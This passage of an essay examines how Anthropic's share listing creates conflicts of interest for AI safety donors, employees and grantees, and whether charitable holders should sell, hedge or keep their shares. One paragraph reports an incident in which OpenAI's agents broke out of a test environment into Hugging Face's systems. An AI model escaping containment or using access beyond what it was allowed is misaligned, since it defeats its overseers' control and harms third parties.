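The essay says its argument would be wrong if more than half of the field's funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings had led to binding constraints on Anthropic. Several things could make it wrong. Governments in Britain, the US and the EU now pay for some safety work, and foundations with no roots in effective altruism, such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, have begun to fund it. Existing funders may also have good rules on conflicts of interest, though these could not be checked for the essay. And employees don't always protect their industry, since some people who work for drug companies give to the industry's critics.

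A better test would follow the same donors over time. If Anthropic employees gave more to campaigns for strict limits after selling their shares than before, the shares would be a likely explanation, unless the employees sold because they had changed their minds about the company.

The political donations so far don't fit the prediction neatly. According to Transformer, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 by March 2026 to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom AI safety supporters regard as champions of their cause. These employees were helping to elect people who want to regulate their employer. But Anthropic also supports some regulation, so the donations don't show whether its staff would fund candidates who back rules the company opposes.

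### What people have done about the conflict

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit, partly, Tuna has said, to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. They no longer gain personally from that stake if the share price rises, but the nonprofit would have more to give away, so they still have a conflict. Outsiders can't examine how the nonprofit handles it because the nonprofit hasn't been named.

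Moskovitz has spoken out despite the second conflict. In a New York Times report published on the day trading began, and excerpted by Matrice Jacobine, he said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other leading lab should slow down. The shares had just become worth billions to his philanthropy. But a statement to a newspaper is unlikely to move the share price much. Funding a campaign that might slow Anthropic down would be a harder test of whether the shares bias him.

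Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up all his shares by resigning in September 2026, after four months at the company and two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. His resignation post, which warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, had more than 115 million views. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. Most researchers who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares before they left.

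Coxon's warning is more credible because he gave up the money, but he still has a conflict of interest because he holds equity in OpenAI, where he used to work. He said he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He did not accuse Anthropic of already putting profit first, and he said he had not seen it compromise on safety to keep up with competitors.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company does not yet have a plan. Hubinger still works there and presumably owns shares, so shares don't always keep people silent, at least about the danger. But outsiders have no way to count the employees who decided not to speak.

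People can also warn about AI while profiting from it. Randall (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that leaders of the AI companies were calling for a slowdown in the same month that Anthropic pursued a listing at a valuation of $2 trillion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought listing his own company would be "ill-advised".

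The Public Benefit Fund has a narrower safeguard, Anthropic's rule against using the fund's shares for politics. The rule prevents the company from buying political influence with the shares, but it also prevents the fund from paying for a campaign for stricter limits on AI. It does not affect which research groups the fund might support.

The rule doesn't cover Anthropic's other money, though the company has set some limits on that too. It barred Public First Action from using a $20 million gift to influence federal elections, a spokesperson confirmed in Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Many people had expected the group to spend the money on the midterm elections.

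Some groups refuse money that could bias them. METR told Transformer that it had turned down donations to preserve both its actual and perceived impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, doesn't take personal gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. Refusing these gifts removes the most direct form of the third conflict, but it means giving up a lot of money when those employees are about to become some of the field's richest donors.

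### Grants to critics of the labs

Holly Elmore makes the most direct accusation of bias. She runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and Transformer reports her public claim that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". If she is right, the shares have already affected which groups get funding.

Possible bias is worth taking seriously because Coefficient's main funders invested early in Anthropic, and one of Coefficient's co-founders is married to Anthropic's president. But Coefficient may instead doubt that public campaigning works, or may not want its reputation tied to protests. By early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had also stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on the possible sentience of AI systems, and groups associated with the rationalist community, such as the Machine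 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from most of those cuts, though MIRI is a partial exception because it also wants to stop the race to build more powerful AI.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said Coefficient didn't have the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. His denial is no better as evidence than Elmore's accusation. To settle the matter, somebody would have to compare Coefficient's rejected and accepted applications and check whether critics of Anthropic did worse than equally promising groups, but funders seldom publish their rejections.

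A funder's shares could also affect how a group treats the labs' competitors. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

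Redwood's money came from Coefficient, so part of the wealth behind it may be invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. An investigator who wanted to please such a funder might be too hard on OpenAI or, in another investigation, too easy on Anthropic. The Next Web doesn't allege either bias, but it is concerned that shares in the companies under investigation will fund the next round of such investigations.

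Journalists can have this conflict as well. Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient, the organisation Elmore accused. It published her accusation anyway.

### What medical research suggests

Medical researchers have studied the effects of industry funding for about 25 years, and they have thousands of trials similar enough to compare, which AI safety lacks. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence, combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review found, as earlier ones had, that trials funded by companies favour the companies' products more often than other trials do.

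The size of the difference depends on what researchers compare:

| Type of work | More industry involvement | Less industry involvement | How many times as often the first group was favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited clinical trials, 2019–2022 | 92% favourable (industry money only) | 80% favourable (industry and other money) | 1.15 |
| Animal studies of statins | 95% favourable (some industry money) | 75% favourable (none) | 1.26 (range 0.99 to 1.60) |
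| Medical guidelines | Conflict of interest | No conflict of interest | 1.26 (range 0.93 to 1.69) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, so a range that includes 1 means that chance alone could explain the difference.

The clinical trial figures come from *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which reports an odds ratio of 2.9. The rates of favourable results differ by less than threefold, because an odds ratio exaggerates the gap when most results in both groups are favourable. The gap between wholly industry-funded and fully independent trials might be larger, since every trial in this comparison had some industry money. But companies may choose to fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, in which case some of the gap would exist even if every researcher were fair.

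*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that studies of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, showed larger benefits when they had no industry money. Yet the studies with industry money more often drew conclusions in the drug's favour, doing so in 18 of 19 cases. If there was a bias, it was probably in how researchers interpreted their results. AI safety evaluations may be vulnerable to the same bias, because evaluators can report every test score correctly and still be too ready to judge the risk acceptable.

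Medical guidelines, which recommend how doctors should treat patients, are closer to policy work, but the evidence on them is weaker. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review with a best estimate that guidelines were 26% more likely to make favourable recommendations when there was a conflict of interest. The data were also consistent with no effect or a small effect in the opposite direction.

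Bias could be weaker or stronger in AI safety research than in drug research. A drug company pays for tests of its own product and can often choose how researchers run them. An Anthropic employee who donates to a safety group doesn't control its research, and may be giving because the company's work worries her. But a drug trial normally has a fixed measure of success, such as how many patients survive, while safety researchers still disagree about what to measure.

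If the 26% bias suspected in medicine carried over to AI safety, evaluators who depended on the employees of a model's maker would judge the model acceptably safe about 76% of the time, compared with 60% for independent evaluators. A statistician would need about 140 comparable evaluations from each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. AI safety has far fewer, so a bias that large could exist without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

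Evidence from medicine also suggests that a conflict-of-interest policy can miss the organisation's own finances. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* looked at 95 medical organisations that published guidelines in 2012. Of these, 80% had a conflict-of-interest policy and 63% took money from drug companies, medical device companies and similar businesses. About half of the guidelines had a statement on the committee members' financial ties, but only 1% had one on the organisation's own ties. In AI safety, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from employees of the leading labs when Transformer checked in March 2026.

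## Should holders sell, keep or hedge their AI shares?

Most people who hold Anthropic shares for charity should probably sell a large part of them as soon as they can. Few chose the shares as a hedge. Anthropic's employees received theirs as pay, and Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna invested early. A safety funder may have good reasons to own some AI shares, but they don't justify keeping nearly all of a charitable fund in one company.

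### Where the first dollar should go

In Dickens's first model, donors in roughly this position did better to put their next dollar in a diversified portfolio than in a hedge, with any realistic inputs. The diversified portfolio was still slightly better when half the donor's money was already in it. He considered this the model's most robust result.

The result assumes that value per dollar rises in proportion to AI progress and no faster, that trading the shares has no effect on the company, and that the donor ignores what other donors own. Dickens later accepted that donors who can't borrow should probably choose the hedge.

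Borrowing matters much less to somebody who has everything in Anthropic. In Dickens's framework, a dollar in any asset is worth roughly:

expected return − *γ* × (covariance with everything the donor owns) + (covariance with AI progress)

The table applies this to a donor whose whole fund is in Anthropic shares with a volatility of 80%. The other inputs come from Dickens, including a risk aversion (*γ*) of 2 and a correlation of 0.2 between AI shares and AI progress. All figures are in percentage points a year.

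| Where the dollar is | Expected return | Cost of moving with Anthropic | Benefit of paying off when AI moves fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares | 7 | −128 | 2.2 | −118.8 |
| Other AI shares | 7 | −28 | 0.7 | −20.3 |
| Global mix of shares and bonds | 5 | −8.6 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Cash | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first total looks absurd because the model very heavily penalizes holding all one's money in such a volatile share. The ranking of the options matters more than the size of the totals. Cash does best for the first dollar. Other AI shares do worse than the global mix, even without borrowing, because they would probably fall along with the Anthropic shares the donor still has.

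The costs shrink as she sells. Once Anthropic shares are down to about a third of her fund and the rest is in cash, the next dollar is better invested in the global mix than held in cash. Other AI shares are a better investment than the mix only when Anthropic is below about a tenth of the fund.

How much Anthropic stock she should keep depends mostly on how well she expects it to do. If the rest of her fund is in the global mix, she would need to expect a return of about 21% a year to justify keeping a tenth of the fund in Anthropic, and about 66% a year to justify keeping half. At an expected return of 30%, she should keep about 18% of the fund in Anthropic, or about 36% if the shares' volatility were 60% instead of 80%.

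These figures are well below the 83% for the whole field in the earlier two-case example. In that example, AI shares always rise when money matters most, whereas here the link between share prices and the need for money is weak.

Dickens's assumption that other donors don't matter is the easiest to challenge. A single employee should apply the formula to the combined holdings of all safety donors. If three quarters of those holdings were in Anthropic, the order in the table would stay the same. If nearly all of them were in other assets, risk would not be a reason for a small donor to sell her Anthropic shares.

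### Ways to sell or insure

For a fund that is free to trade, the table shows what $100 million of shares would become after a year under each option, ignoring tax and interest. For the quarterly sales, it assumes the price moves in a straight line.

| What the fund does | Price falls 60% | Price unchanged | Price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | $40m | $100m | $200m |
| Sells everything now | $100m | $100m | $100m |
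| Sells a quarter now and a quarter every three months | $77.5m | $100m | $137.5m |
| Sells half and keeps half | $70m | $100m | $150m |
| Keeps everything and buys put options | $57.5m | $87.5m | $187.5m |

Selling in stages doesn't improve the average result, and in this example the holder still bears nearly half the risk of keeping all the shares for the whole year. Its main advantage is that the holder decides once. She can't keep waiting for last month's price to come back, and outsiders have less reason to suspect that she sold on inside knowledge. Very large holders also need time, because a sudden sale would lower the price they get.

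A fund that keeps a fixed fraction of its money in AI shares has to trade whenever their price moves. Suppose it wants 20% of its $100 million in Anthropic. If the shares double, they become $40 million out of $120 million, and the fund sells $16 million to return to 20%. It therefore raises the most cash after a surge, which is when a mission hedger expects to need it. After a fall, the fund would have to buy more Anthropic shares to return to 20%, but a safety funder could reasonably skip those purchases.

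A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price. The last row assumes put options to sell at 30% below today's price. With 80% volatility and a 4% interest rate, they cost about $12.5 million for one year under the standard Black–Scholes pricing formula. That is a lot to pay every year, and after a 60% fall in the share price the fund still has less than if it had sold half its shares.

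The fund could cover almost the whole cost of the puts by selling the right to buy its shares at twice today's price. It would then end the year with between $70 million and $200 million. It would give up only the gains beyond a doubling, which the field might struggle to spend anyway. In theory, this suits a safety funder better than buying puts alone.

Most holders can't sell or hedge yet. A lock-up forbids every sale in the table except the small batches it releases early. Lock-up agreements normally forbid options and short sales too, because these pass on the price risk without a sale. Company rules still apply after the lock-up ends. *Shares eligible for future sale*, the law firm Cooley's model wording for a prospectus, makes sales subject to the insider trading policy as well as the lock-up. Such policies commonly ban employees from trading options on their employer's shares. If Anthropic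 goes ahead with compulsory trading plans, its staff will have to sell on a schedule whether they want to or not.

Anthropic's co-founders had one early chance to sell, at the listing, where each sold about $280 million of shares, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). They can sell another 29% of their shares about 180 days after the listing.

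Tax is a poor reason to keep shares that are already in a donor-advised fund, since the sponsor pays no tax when it sells them. Keeping them is the same as buying them at today's price, so a donor who wouldn't buy them today should advise the sponsor to sell when it can.

Giving earlier is the only protection that doesn't require permission, but the donor needs other money to do it. An employee with savings in an index fund can give cash now and later keep more of the proceeds from her Anthropic shares. Anthropic wouldn't match that gift, because it matches only donations of shares.

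### Protecting grants without selling

A funder with locked-up shares can still decide who bears the price risk by promising grants in either dollars or shares. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and the match were worth about $156 billion on the day of the listing and $144 billion at the close two trading days later. Anthropic's $50 million gift to the San Francisco Foundation did not lose value, because Anthropic had promised it in dollars.

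Safety funders can likewise promise either dollars or shares. If a fund promises a research group $1 million a year, the group can plan its hiring around that sum. If the fund instead promises the number of shares that $1 million buys today, a 60% fall in the share price would leave the group with $400,000. Groups that receive shares directly can avoid most of this risk by selling them the same day.

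Promising a grant in dollars protects the group only if the fund has enough cash to pay it. Otherwise, the fund has to cut its other grants to cover the loss, as the Packard Foundation did. In the earlier stress test, grants fell by half because the fund paid out a fixed percentage of its remaining assets. If it had set aside its $20 million of cash for grants, it could have kept paying $5 million a year for four years without selling any shares.

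By then, the shares may have recovered, as Facebook's did in a little over a year. If they haven't, the fund has $32 million left and can pay only $1.6 million a year at the old rate of 5%. During the four years covered by the cash reserve, grantees can look for other money and the fund can judge whether the loss is permanent.

In *AI stocks could crash*, Todd advised anyone who runs an AI safety organisation to have a plan for tighter funding. The simplest plan is to hold reserves. A group that spends $3 million a year and gets 60% of it from Anthropic donors would be short by $900,000 a year if those donors halved their giving. Six months' spending in reserve would cover that gap for 20 months, long enough to apply to other funders and let some contracts run out.

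The group should keep this reserve in cash or short-term government bonds. An index fund is riskier than it looks, because the owners of AI labs, chipmakers and other companies building AI infrastructure make up around 30% of the S&P 500. A crash in AI shares would shrink a reserve held in one just as donors started to cut back.

### Does owning the shares speed up AI?

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private sale alongside it. Anthropic has received nothing from the trades since then because they are between investors, as Carpendale explains in an account of divestment.

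The November buyers helped pay for more AI, since Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. But a single buyer made very little difference. Novaknown reports that investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, so if one charity had stayed away, another investor would have bought its shares at the same price.

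People who sell existing shares can affect Anthropic only through the share price. A lower price means Anthropic must issue more shares to raise the same money, pay its staff or buy another company. Suppose, generously, that selling 1% of a company's shares lowers the price by 1%, and that the fall lasts until the company next raises money. Bercea calculates in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.10 trillion at the listing price. If Anthropic then sold as many new shares as it did in November, it would raise about 11 cents less for each dollar of existing shares that holders had sold.

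That is an upper estimate, because the price may recover long before the next share sale and Anthropic could make up the difference by issuing slightly more shares. If the seller gives the dollar to a safety group, the grant probably matters more than the 11 cents. If Anthropic did slow down, its customers could go to OpenAI or Google, so AI development as a whole might not slow.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic about selling. In *Analyzing divestment* (2019), he argued that divestment can be a cost-effective way to make a harmful company do less, and that the first dollar divested is extremely effective because divesting it costs the investor almost nothing.

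The reasoning behind that last point is sound. An investor who already holds the ideal amount of a share loses very little by holding slightly less, and the loss grows with the square of the change. With the volatility and risk aversion used above, an investor with $1 million who held the ideal amount would lose the equivalent of $64 a year by selling $10,000 of the share. If she sold $100,000, she would lose the equivalent of $6,400 a year, a hundred times as much for a sale ten times as large.

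Christiano thought an investor could cut a harmful company's output by more than $5 for each dollar she gave up. One critic thought this implausible, because companies could then ruin their competitors cheaply by betting against their shares. According to Dickens, Jonathan Harris, who founded the Total Portfolio Project, found in an unpublished calculation that divestment reduces a company's activity only negligibly.

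Anthropic's charitable holders can start selling before deciding whether Harris or Christiano is right. They own far more than the ideal amount, so their first sales would reduce their risk and make sense even if Harris is right. The disagreement matters only for the last tenth or fifth of the holding, which a mission hedger would keep and someone following Christiano's argument would sell. The hedging benefit of that portion is so small that even a slight effect on Anthropic might outweigh it.

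Shareholders can also keep their shares and try to change the company by voting. Hart and Zingales (2022) compared voting with selling in a model. If most investors care even slightly about the harm a company does, voting leads to the best outcome for society, while selling does so only if everybody cares a great deal. When most investors are selfish, selling works better than voting, though usually neither is enough.

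A charity that sells its Anthropic shares gives up almost no influence over the company, because the co-founders' special share outvotes all the others on general matters and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The co-founders wouldn't lose their influence either, because their special share is separate from the shares they have pledged.

A campaign to sell could still put pressure on managers, but *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* finds that this depends on how they are paid. Managers who benefit from a high share price in the short term may give in, while those with long-term incentives will ignore a small campaign. If their pay depends on the shares' return, a campaign can even reward them, because a lower price today leaves more room for a rise later. Anthropic's founders each still own about 237 million shares and can't sell most of them for months, so a brief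 fall in the price is unlikely to influence their decisions.

*Socially Responsible Divestment* (2024) suggests a more flexible approach, in which an investor buys a harmful company's shares only if it has taken steps to reform. Safety donors could copy this by agreeing to keep some shares only while Anthropic met certain safety conditions. But a donor who needs to diversify will sell regardless of what Anthropic does, so her threat to sell gives Anthropic little reason to meet the conditions.

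Some critics object to holding AI shares on moral grounds, regardless of these effects. They compare safety donors who own the shares to animal welfare donors who invest in factory farms. The comparison fits a donor who buys more AI shares as a hedge. It is harsh on an engineer who received her shares as pay and plans to give them away, though it becomes fairer if she still holds them years after the lock-up ends.

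### What early sellers gave up

People who sold Anthropic shares early have missed large gains. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026. Bercea gives a valuation of $965 billion in May, which included $65 billion of new money, so the older shares were worth $900 billion, or about 2.4 times the February figure. An employee who sold $1 million of shares in February would have had about $2.4 million by keeping them until May.

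At the listing in November, the fully diluted valuation was about $1.5 trillion. Without the new shares that Anthropic sold that week, it was $1.4 trillion, or 1.45 times the May figure. Combined with the rise up to May, that is a 3.4-fold increase. Anthropic also issued shares to its staff in those months, so the gain per share was probably closer to threefold, which matches the growth in the co-founders' pledge. By selling in February, the employee gave up about $2 million.

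Todd has made the same argument about the future. Replying to a reader who wanted safety donors to divest, he imagined AI companies growing from 5% of the stock market to more than 50% as AI transforms the economy. Money kept in their shares would then end up worth at least ten times as much as the same money in an index fund. Todd felt uneasy about the conflicts of interest, but doubted they were bad enough to justify giving up 90% of the money. His 5% now looks low. If AI companies grew from 30% of the market to 60%, their shares would do only twice as well as the index, and a donor who had moved the money into an index fund would still share in much of the gain.

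The February seller's loss is also smaller when measured by how much good the money does. Coefficient expects its AI safety commitments to nearly triple between 2025 and 2026. If an extra dollar does a third as much good once the field's budget has tripled, $3 million given after the increase does about as much good as $1 million given before it.

More importantly, the seller couldn't know in February that the price would triple. A share with 80% volatility and an average return of 10% a year has about a 5% chance of tripling within a year and a 28% chance of losing at least half its value. Its median result is a 20% loss, because rare, very large gains pull up the average. Anthropic's employees may have had good reasons to expect more, but employees of most start-ups believe they have such reasons too.

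People who kept shares that later fell get less attention. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, hurting staff who had kept theirs.

Judging a sale in hindsight can also give opposite answers within days, even though the original decision hasn't changed. Anthropic's co-founders sold shares at $83, which looked shrewd when the stock closed at $81.91 on 24 November. By the close on 3 December, the shares each of them had sold would have been worth $128 million more.

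A partial sale makes either mistake smaller. If the employee had owned $1 million of shares in February, kept 18% and sold the rest, she would have had about $1.36 million at the listing. If the shares had fallen 60% instead, she would have had about $890,000.
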